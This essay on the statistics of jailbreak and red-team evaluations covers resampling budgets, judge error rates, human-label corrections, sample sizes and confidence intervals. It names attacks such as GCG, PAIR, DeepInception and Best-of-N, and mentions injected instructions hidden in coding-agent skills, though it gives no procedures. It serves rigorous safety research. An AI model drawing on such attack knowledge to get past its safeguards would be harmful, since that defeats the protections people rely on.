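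The prompts alone can make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from Chu and colleagues' earlier comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if answered, seven to be borderline and two to be clearly acceptable. A model that answers acceptable prompts is behaving properly, but its answers raise the baseline score, which leaves less room for an attack to increase it.

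### More attempts raise the success rate

Suppose each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

The table shows what happens when a filter halves p from 1% to 0.5% on every prompt.

| Attempts per prompt | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Difference (points) | Relative reduction |
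|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 4.7 | 49% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% | 24.0 | 38% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.7 | 0.7% |

The filter is equally effective in every row. Each delta is correct for an attacker with that number of tries, so a developer has to decide which attacker matters. But if the two conditions have different numbers of attempts, the delta doesn't describe any attacker. With p at 1%, an evaluator who tries plain requests once and a useless attack 100 times will measure a 62-point increase in ASR.

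Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch like this in a well-known paper. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of prompts against Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, while an older attack called GCG succeeded on 31%. Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the one to send to the judge. GCG had one response per prompt. Even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Generation Exploitation might still be the better attack, but the 58-point lead isn't enough to show that. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the candidate prompts it produces as it runs.

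Repeating a plain request also makes it more likely to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, and the judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had reported a baseline of 31% from single responses, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 attempts. The best jailbreak's delta is therefore 57 points against the published baseline but only 5 points against the resampled one. The 5-point figure is rough because the judges differed. The resampling also used an unusually high temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, of 2.0. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60% on this model, however, so repeating the plain request may have worked better than many of them.

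How much repeated attempts raise the ASR depends on how the chance of success varies across prompts. If a fifth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR is 20% for any number of attempts. If every prompt has a 20% chance, the ASR is 20% for one attempt but 99% for 20. In Luo and Han's tests, the average success rate of plain requests across six models rose from 22.7% with 5 queries per goal to 36.8% with 80. On GPT-4o it rose only from 7% to 11%. If every goal had the same chance per query, the GPT-4o rate would have risen from 7% after 5 queries to 69% after 80. Most goals must therefore have had almost no chance of success, so evaluators can't convert a one-attempt ASR into a many-attempt ASR by putting the average into the formula.

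The spread of success rates across prompts can also change while the average stays the same. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings of Llama 2, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the ASR over 49 attempts rose with temperature because more prompts went from having no real chance of success to having a small one.

### A ranking that reversed

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. In the main experiment on Vicuna, the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests and the DeepInception attack on 32%. Rewriting had up to 25 responses per request, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had one. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting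 fell to 16%, so rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind.

The reversal is too large to blame on the small sample, because the 82-point swing has a standard error of about 13 points if the four rates are independent. But the cause is uncertain, because the new limit also cut rewriting from five searches to one. Each search starts from a different place and builds on its own earlier results, so rewriting lost variety as well as attempts. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not repeat the full experiment to measure how much results vary between runs. They could have separated the two effects by comparing five rewriting searches of one round each with one search of five rounds.

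The number of attempts alone doesn't predict the effect of resampling either. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests, unmodified, 100 times to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, and at least one attempt succeeded for 50% of the requests, according to their strictest judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found 83% with 50 attempts, and Luo and Han found 9% for Llama 2 with 80. The three studies used different prompts and temperatures, and probably different judges, so their results don't show which of these differences matters most.

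Evaluators who want to match budgets must also choose a unit. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that attacks should be compared at either the same budget or the same success rate. By their count, GCG at its default settings needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model's network) for each prompt but only one finished response from the target. Another attack, PAIR, needs about 60,000 forward passes but up to 60 responses, so GCG uses more computation and PAIR uses more queries. Queries matter more if the provider can notice and ban an attacker who keeps trying, while computation matters more if attackers have their own copy of the model.

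### How judge errors change a difference

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags. If the true rate of harmful responses is α, the expected observed rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

If both conditions have the same error rates, the FPR cancels when we subtract one observed rate from the other:

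observed difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference.

Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and a filter lowers the true attack success rate from 40% to 10%. The observed rates are then 42% and 18%. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 24, the relative reduction falls from 75% to 57%, and the odds ratio rises from 0.17 to 0.30. The filter looks weaker by all three measures, even though the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions.

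If a judge's error rates differ between two systems, the systems can appear to differ even when they produce harmful responses equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The observed rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of safe ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. Delta metrics are especially vulnerable to this problem because an attack or defence can change the style of the responses as well as how often they are harmful.

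False positives also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model given 50 attempts per prompt would have a measured ASR of 39.5%, because the judge would flag at least one response for that share of prompts.

### Judges that disagree

Nguyen and colleagues graded their attacks with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is the language model Qwen3-30B, which uses the written StrongREJECT criteria to check whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table shows the share of successes among 150 combinations of request and model.

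| Condition | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages attack | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception attack | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Plain requests | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource languages attack ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under Qwen3. Its delta against plain requests is +83 points under keyword matching and −5 under Qwen3, even though it had four responses per request and the plain requests had one. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which keyword matching counts as a success. They didn't validate the Qwen3 judge against human labels, so the attack's 2.7% success rate under Qwen3 may be too low, but its 96.0% under keyword matching is clearly too high. Qwen3 isn't always the strictest judge, since the classifier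 found no successes for DeepInception.

The judges also gave different ASRs for the plain requests that Nguyen and colleagues repeated 100 times. Keyword matching gave 100%, the classifier 80% and Qwen3 50%. One researcher's informal reading gave about 42%.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) changed only the judge. The study ran 25 categories of attack from Garak, an open-source testing tool, against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. Garak's own judges, most of which match patterns in the text, and a language-model judge then graded the same responses. Their judgments differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories and on more than half of responses in six. In those 22 categories, Garak's judges agreed with a reference language model 72% of the time and the language-model judge agreed with it 89% of the time, although Garak's judges did better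 in four categories. The reference model agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses.

Erez and colleagues conclude that reported ASRs can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. They calculate this margin from the share of responses on which the judge and the reference model disagree, which makes it closer to a worst case, because false positives and false negatives partly cancel in a rate. In the human check, the reference model made ten false positives and four false negatives, so 7% of its labels were wrong, but its overall rate was off by only 3 points.

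*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used far more human labels. The researchers attacked four models with five methods, and people labelled 6,642 of the responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. They considered only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%. Four other judges graded a subset with equal numbers of harmful and safe responses, and their average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

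These accuracies apply only to responses that the first judge had flagged, because the researchers labelled no others. This removed most plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to classify. It also meant that the researchers couldn't measure how many harmful responses the first judge missed. The results do show that a judge that agrees closely with people on ordinary responses may still be inaccurate on the doubtful ones that decide whether an attack counts as successful.

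A judge's errors can also determine whether a difference between two models is statistically significant. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. Under an automated judge, o1 responded safely 87.5% of the time and Claude 78.9% (p ≈ 0.004), by their estimate from a published chart. Under human labels, the rates were 92% and 90% (p ≈ 0.38). The judge underestimated both models' safety, but Claude's by more. In a larger study of about 5.3 million responses, Beyer and colleagues found that ASRs from two widely used judges differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and up to 24 points for some models. If both judges are meant to measure the same thing, at least one must be giving a biased comparison, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

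### Testing the MLCommons judge

The equation for the observed rate provides a check on the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues report that their judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those error rates held in the benchmark, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses, however many were unsafe, but it flagged only 11.08% at baseline and 18.65% under attack. Solving the equation for the true rates of unsafe responses gives −59% and −42%, which is impossible.

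The published error rates therefore can't apply to the benchmark's responses. As long as the judge flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, its FPR on the benchmark was at most 11.08% at baseline and 18.65% under attack. The mismatch most likely comes from the calibration set of 859 labelled responses, which the team generated from 15 seeds, ten attacks and twelve systems. An FPR depends on which safe responses the judge grades, so a calibration set with fewer plain refusals than the benchmark, or more borderline answers, would give a higher FPR.

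The benchmark may therefore be more accurate than its published error rates suggest, but nobody can use those rates to correct its results. They also don't show whether the judge made more mistakes under attack. Suppose that in both conditions the true unsafe rate was 8% and the judge caught 83.6% of unsafe responses. An FPR of 4.8% on plain responses and 13.0% on disguised ones would then reproduce the published unsafe rates almost exactly, and the whole Resilience Gap of 7.57 points would come from the judge's errors. This is only a possibility, and explaining the 21-point gap in the smaller systems this way would require a much larger rise in false positives, about 23 points. But Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge, and the published figures don't rule out this explanation.

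Maple and colleagues hope that grading each system relative to a reference system will absorb some of the error that all systems share, but dividing by the reference system's rate doesn't remove the effect of a constant FPR. Suppose the true unsafe rates are 15% for a system and 5% for the reference, and the judge has a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 10%. The observed rates are then 21.25% and 13.75%. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, which moves the system's grade from "Poor" to "Fair".

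### Correcting the rates with human labels

If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can recover the true rate by solving the same equation:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, an observed rate of 18% becomes (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 10%. In practice evaluators must estimate the error rates from human labels, which adds uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

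[Var(observed rate) + α² Var(TPR) + (1 − α)² Var(FPR)] / (TPR − FPR)².

Suppose the observed rate comes from 1,000 independent responses, so its standard error is 1.2 points. Correcting the rate would raise the standard error to 1.5 points if the error rates were known, and to 3.7 points if evaluators estimated the TPR from 100 harmful responses and the FPR from 100 safe ones. The larger increase comes mostly from uncertainty about the FPR. The correction is still worthwhile, because the uncorrected rate is 8 points too high.

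The number of labels needed to correct a difference depends on whether the judge's error rates can be treated as the same in both conditions. In the filter example, with 1,000 responses per condition, the observed 24-point difference has a standard error of 2.0 points. If the error rates are the same, one set of 200 labels is enough to correct the difference to 30 points with a standard error of 2.9. If they may differ, evaluators need 200 labels for each condition, and the standard error is 5.0. Using a single set when the error rates do differ can produce a measured difference where no real one exists.

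A more efficient method is to take random samples of the flagged and unflagged responses from the evaluation itself and have people label them. The true rate is then

observed rate × share of flagged responses that are harmful + (1 − observed rate) × share of unflagged responses that are harmful.

With labels for 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses in each condition, the corrected 30-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, compared with 5.0 for the same number of labels under the previous method. This method also avoids the MLCommons problem, because the labels come from the responses whose grades the evaluators want to correct.

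*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the ASR by multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. This is only the first half of this formula, so it leaves out harmful responses that the judge missed. The correction also treats each successful attack as if it depended on a single flagged response. If the judge flagged ten responses to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful may be much higher than the chance for any single response.

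Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a new attack or defence check about 100 responses by hand. A check of that size can catch a gross failure, such as counting translations as successes, but it can't establish that a judge is accurate enough for attacks with many attempts. Even if a judge makes no false positives on 100 safe responses, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one false success 78% of the time.

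Human labels contain errors too. Nine people labelled 40 of the MLCommons calibration responses, and the reliability of their final judgments was 0.88. One person labelled the rest, and any bias in that person's judgments would carry over into a rate corrected with those labels.

### How settings change the result

Attack researchers make many technical choices that their papers may not mention. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 prompts and varied details on which competent researchers might differ: the chat template (the text that marks where each message begins and ends), the rule for excluding unusable characters from the attack, and the model's numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% across five versions. It fell to 47% when they removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

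Chance may explain part of the 14-point range. Five independent rates near 77%, each measured on 100 prompts, would typically span about 10 points even if the true rates were equal, though using the same prompts should reduce the span. The fall to 47% is too large to be due to chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the drop in a similar test on Llama 2 either, where mishandling one invisible space character cut GCG's ASR after 250 steps from 91% to 63%.

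These differences are as large as many of the effects researchers want to measure. A researcher who copies an undefended attack success rate of 85% from one paper and measures 71% with a new defence might report a 14-point improvement that comes entirely from differences in the template and numerical precision. Rerunning the baseline with the same code avoids this.

Attacks also have their own settings, and the choice of which to report changes the estimand. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine configurations of PAIR on the open-weight model Mistral-7B. The best had an ASR of 69% and the average was 39.7%. For another attack, bijection learning, the best of 36 configurations reached 81% and the average was 15.9%. Comparing a new attack's best configuration with an older attack's default could therefore produce a large delta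 even if the older attack would do equally well after tuning. Comparing averages can also mislead, because an average depends on how many poor configurations the researchers include. For bijection learning, 15 of the 36 never succeeded.

In the same study, at least one of the 36 bijection configurations succeeded on each of the 100 prompts. Defenders should take that seriously, but it is a success rate over 36 attempts. The right comparison is with 36 attempts using the best configuration, or with 36 plain requests. Without it, we can't tell how much of the success comes from varying the configuration and how much from repeated attempts.

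A defence's delta also holds only for the attacks tested. Beyer and colleagues note that R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, remained susceptible to PAIR.

### Comparing two releases of a benchmark

The fall in the MLCommons benchmark's average gap, from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, isn't evidence of progress, because the two releases tested different systems in different ways. The choice of systems alone could account for most of the fall. In version 1.0, the three smaller systems had a mean gap close to the version 0.5 average, and the five larger ones pulled the overall figure down. The team had aimed for five systems of each size, which would have given a gap of about 10 points at the same class averages. The larger systems may really be more resilient, but a difference between kinds of model within one release wouldn't show that models had improved between releases.

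To measure progress, MLCommons could run some of the version 0.5 systems through version 1.0. Any change in their gaps would come from the benchmark or from chance, since the models would be the same. The team could then compare old and new systems on the same seeds, attacks and judge.

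## How many prompts and repeated runs a comparison needs

Two rates can differ by chance even when the judge, settings and number of attempts match. Larger samples reduce these chance differences but don't correct a judge's mistakes. The number of prompts an evaluator needs depends on the size of the difference, the rates themselves, whether both conditions use the same prompts, and how similar the prompts are to one another.

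### The samples researchers use

Beyer and colleagues write that most safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that researchers often test only some of them. They cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. They calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. The difference between two such rates, each measured on a separate set of 150 prompts, would be even less certain, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

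Beyer and colleagues also rechecked a published claim that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than existing models. As already described, o1's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on harmful requests was not significant under human labels. The public evidence on harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of 250 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about stabbing a balloon. By their estimate from a published chart, o1 handled 232 of these correctly and Claude 222. That 4-point lead isn't significant (p ≈ 0.12), so the two public datasets don't establish that o1 improved on both counts. Beyer and colleagues still consider the original finding sound because it also rests on larger internal datasets, but outsiders can't check these because they aren't public.

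### Separate prompts for each condition

To plan a sample, an evaluator chooses two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of announcing a difference when none exists. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If each condition has its own prompts and each prompt runs once, the number of prompts per condition is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

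where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². A difference of 1.96 standard errors is just significant at 5%, and the extra 0.84 raises the power from 50% to 80%.

Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 prompts per condition. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430. Halving the difference would normally quadruple the number of prompts needed, but here it rises only slightly because rates near zero vary much less from one sample to the next.

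By the same formula, when rates are near 50%, 40 prompts per condition are enough to detect only true differences of about 30 points or more, and 159 prompts are enough for differences of about 16 points or more. The XSTest comparison would have needed about 820 prompts per model to detect a true difference of 4 points.

When samples are small, the differences that reach significance are also exaggerated. With 50 prompts per condition and rates near 50%, a measured difference must be about 19 percentage points to be significant. If the true difference is 10 points, every significant result in the right direction will be at least about 1.9 times too large. Published differences will therefore be inflated if journals and developers publish only significant results.

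Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small samples are adequate for large effects. Detecting an attack that raises the rate from 10% to 40% takes only about 30 prompts per condition. Some attacks are also so expensive to run that requiring 400 prompts would exclude many academic groups. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new dataset include a small fixed subset for development, and that researchers run the full set for their main claims.

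*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, calculates how many items a test needs to detect a given difference. It can also simulate cases in which the same items are hard for both models.

### The same prompts in both conditions

When both conditions use the same prompts, the evaluator can look at which items changed. Call an item "fixed" if the response was harmful without the defence and safe with it, and "broken" if the reverse happened. Items with the same result in both conditions don't affect the difference between the rates. If the defence has no effect on the overall rate, a changed item is equally likely to be fixed or broken, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for that. For large samples it uses the statistic

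(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken),

which is significant at 5% when it exceeds 3.84. For small samples, evaluators can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

Consider two defences, each tested on 200 prompts, with the same net gain of 10 prompts, or 5 points.

| Defence | Fixed | Broken | Net gain | Exact p-value | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 points | 0.002 | 2 to 8 points |
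| B | 30 | 20 | 5 points | 0.20 | −2 to 12 points |

A fair coin almost never lands the same way ten times out of ten, so the result for A is strong evidence. In 50 tosses, a fair coin splits 30 to 20 or more unevenly about a fifth of the time, so the other defence's result is much weaker evidence. The two ASRs alone wouldn't show this difference, because both defences could have lowered the ASR by the same amount, say from 40% to 35%.

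The number of prompts for a paired comparison is

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the net change and *d* is the share of items that flip in either direction. If 15% of items are fixed and 5% broken, *d* is 0.20, δ is 0.10 and the test needs about 150 prompts. Running each one twice makes 300 responses, compared with 770 for separate samples at 50% and 40%. The saving comes from items that behave the same way in both conditions. If results in the two conditions were unrelated, half of all items would flip at those rates, and the paired formula would also give 385.

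A paired test might have found a significant difference on XSTest. Beyer and colleagues had only totals, so they treated the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same 250 prompts. If o1 failed on no more than five prompts that Claude handled correctly, an exact McNemar's test would find o1's 10-prompt lead significant.

The same uncertainty affects a defence that *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested on coding agents. The attacks hide in "skills", which are packages of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Adding trusted safety instructions reduced successful attacks from 25 of 60 cases to 18. If the samples were independent, this difference would have a p-value of about 0.18, and detecting it reliably would take about 260 cases per condition. If the results were paired, it would be significant only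 if at most one attack that failed without the instructions succeeded with them, and the totals don't show how many did.

Jin and colleagues also tested a set of runtime guardrails on a different agent, and successes went from 19 of 60 to 20. If we treat the samples as independent, the 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a reduction of 15 percentage points to an increase of 18, which is too wide to conclude that the guardrails don't work.

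### Prediction noise and data noise

Jin and colleagues ran the first agent three times on the same 60 cases without the defence, and the attacks succeeded on 25, 25 and 29 of them. In one of the six risk categories, the count rose from 2 of 10 in the first run to 6 of 10 in the second. A separate comparison in the same paper lists 23 successes for the same agent and cases. With the defence, 18 attacks succeeded, so the drop is between 8 and 18 percentage points, depending on which figure is used as the baseline.

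This variation is prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same item differently each time. Data noise arises from which items the evaluators happened to sample. If N items each run K times in both conditions, the variance of the measured average change is

(D + P / K) / N,

where D is the variance of the true changes across items and P is the prediction variance of one run in each condition, added together. More runs reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both.

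*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example for a single rate. If items' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, prediction noise makes up two-thirds of the variance. Running every item twice cuts the total variance by a third and running every item four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured prediction noise and data noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. Models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard, so pairing cancels much of the data noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

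For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different if each is run once and their results are not paired by task. Either pairing the results or averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. A true difference equal to the threshold would be detected only half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the true difference must be about 1.4 times as large.

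All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and the balance between data noise and prediction noise may differ for attacks. In Luo and Han's tests, most plain requests to GPT-4o had almost no chance of success. Rerunning such items almost always gives the same result, so nearly all the uncertainty about the baseline comes from the choice of items. The balance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, another programming test, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, although the total stayed about the same.

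The table shows how the balance affects the earlier paired example, a 10-point change with 20% of items flipping in a single run.

| Runs per prompt in each condition | Prompts needed if two-thirds of the variance is prediction noise | Prompts needed if one-third is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 100 | 125 |
| 4 | 75 | 110 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 100 |

Running each prompt four times halves the number of prompts needed in the middle column, but doubles the number of responses from 300 to 600. So when prompts are plentiful and the number of responses is the main constraint, adding new prompts is always better than rerunning old ones. Reruns make sense when good prompts are scarce or hard to produce, as with agent tasks that each need their own software environment. Reruns alone are also enough when the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of items, such as a developer's list of known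 failures. Data noise doesn't matter there because there is no wider population to generalise to.

An evaluator who reruns items should not count each response as a separate item. The simplest correct method is to average the runs for each item in each condition, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error from the N per-item differences. Item-level results also give a much better estimate of prediction noise than the spread of a few totals, such as Jin and colleagues' 25, 25 and 29. In Wang's simulation of 100 items with five runs each, the estimate from totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual items.

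Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise, even though this may take less computation than other methods. Suppose a true-or-false test has items whose chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the likelier answer, so every item scores 0 or 1. This removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is the same as for a single run at normal temperature. The average score can also change. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, it rises from 67% to 75%, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate, but of a different quantity.

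### Prompts that resemble one another

The formulas so far assume independent items. Safety benchmarks often break this assumption by disguising one request in many ways or filling one template with many requests. Responses in such a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, so each one adds less information than an independent response would. The standard correction divides the number of responses by the design effect,

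1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of responses per cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between clusters.

For one system and one hazard, the MLCommons benchmark applies eleven attacks to each of 24 seed prompts, giving 264 responses. If the correlation ρ between responses to the same seed were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4, and the responses would carry as much information as 66 independent ones. At an unsafe rate of 18.65%, the standard error would be 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 if all 264 responses were independent. Doubling the seeds would raise the effective sample from 66 to 132, but adding attacks could never raise it above 24 / 0.3 = 80.

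Maple and colleagues call the baseline the easiest sample to enlarge, and a rough calculation supports them. At the benchmark's average rates, one system's gap for one hazard would have a standard error of about 8.0 points, assuming the errors in the two conditions are unrelated. Ten more baseline runs of each seed would take 240 responses and lower it to about 6.2 points if the same correlation applied. Doubling the number of seeds would take 288 responses and lower it to about 5.7 points. New seeds are the better use of responses here, although somebody has to find and check them.

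Measured correlations within clusters vary widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew repeated samples of 100 mathematics problems from a benchmark that generates variants of each template. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, and 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks grouped by software project, the correlation was only about 0.04. Miller found that allowing for clusters multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one reading test and by 3 on another. Safety evaluators therefore have to measure ρ for their own prompts. For example, SkillSafetyBench builds its 155 cases from 47 tasks, so its effective sample size could be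 close to 155 or to 47, depending on ρ.

Clustered standard errors correct for this after the test by treating each cluster as the independent unit, but they are unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu tested a related method, resampling whole templates, and found that 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. Widening ordinary intervals by a design effect estimated from other questions worked better. For samples concentrated on a few templates, those intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

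Evaluators can also misapply the design effect by correcting for groups that aren't clusters. Qiu grouped mathematics problems by subject and difficulty, and the design-effect formula predicted the extra variance well when the mix of groups changed from sample to sample. When the mix was fixed, the ordinary intervals were adequate. MLCommons fixes the number of seeds for each hazard, so large differences between hazards don't by themselves make the overall rate less precise. The relevant correlation is between responses to the same seed within a hazard.

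### Comparing two gaps

Comparing two changes, such as two models' gaps, takes a larger sample than measuring either change alone. If the two measured changes are independent and equally precise, the difference between them has twice the variance of either one, so detecting a 10-point difference between two changes takes twice as many prompts as detecting a 10-point change.

The difference between two gaps is usually smaller than the gaps themselves. The required sample size scales with the inverse square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples it, and the doubled variance raises that to eight times. In the paired example, 150 prompts are enough to show that a defence lowers the ASR by 10 points. Showing that it lowers the ASR by 5 points more on one model than on another takes about 1,200 prompts, each run in four conditions. Comparing two attacks that share a baseline avoids the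 doubled variance, because the baseline cancels.

If an MLCommons system's 264 baseline responses are independent and its responses under attack have the design effect of 4 from the earlier example, its overall gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points at the benchmark's average rates. Two such systems' gaps would have to differ by almost 10 points for the benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same seeds for both systems should lower this figure somewhat, but it is still large compared with the differences that probably separate the larger systems.

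A full ranking of eight systems involves 28 pairwise comparisons. If all eight were equally resilient and each comparison used the 5% level, one or two "significant" differences would probably appear by chance. Dividing the significance level by 28 makes this unlikely but doubles the sample needed for each comparison. Holm's method, which *evalci* applies to every pair, gives the same protection with slightly less loss of power.

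### Rates near zero

The usual 95% interval for an observed rate p from n results is p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]. It relies on the normal approximation, which works badly for small samples and rare events. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the interval has zero width when every result is the same, so an evaluator who sees no successes would report a rate of zero with no uncertainty. In the paper's simulations with 100 items and true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

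Coverage is much worse than that average when the true success rate is near zero. If an attack's true success rate is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 prompts will record no successes, and the interval will exclude the true rate in all of them. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Three other intervals avoid this problem. Clopper and Pearson's exact interval uses the binomial distribution directly and contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. Wilson's interval is an approximation that stays between 0% and 100%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely, and after *s* successes in *n* attempts it takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution.

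| Successes in 100 prompts | Normal approximation | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.6% to 7.0% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. But for a claim that a model is safe, the exact interval's guaranteed coverage may justify the extra width.

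The choice of statistical method can decide whether a defence appears to work. Suppose attacks succeed on 5 of 100 prompts without a filter and on 0 of another 100 with it. The normal approximation gives an interval of 0.7 to 9.3 percentage points for the reduction, which is significant, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06, which isn't. The Bayesian method gives a 98.6% probability that the filter lowers the success rate. If the same 100 prompts were used in both conditions, and the filter stopped all five successful attacks without letting any new ones through, an exact McNemar's test would also give a p-value of 0.06. That test can reach the 5% level only if the outcome changes on at least six prompts. If plain attacks succeed on 1% of prompts, even a perfect defence therefore needs about 790 prompts for an 80% chance of a significant result.

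An evaluator who observes no successes can still set an upper limit on the rate. With 95% confidence, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to all 520, the upper limit on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. A limit of 1% requires 299 prompts without a harmful response, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with AdvBench will find no harmful responses 59% of the time.

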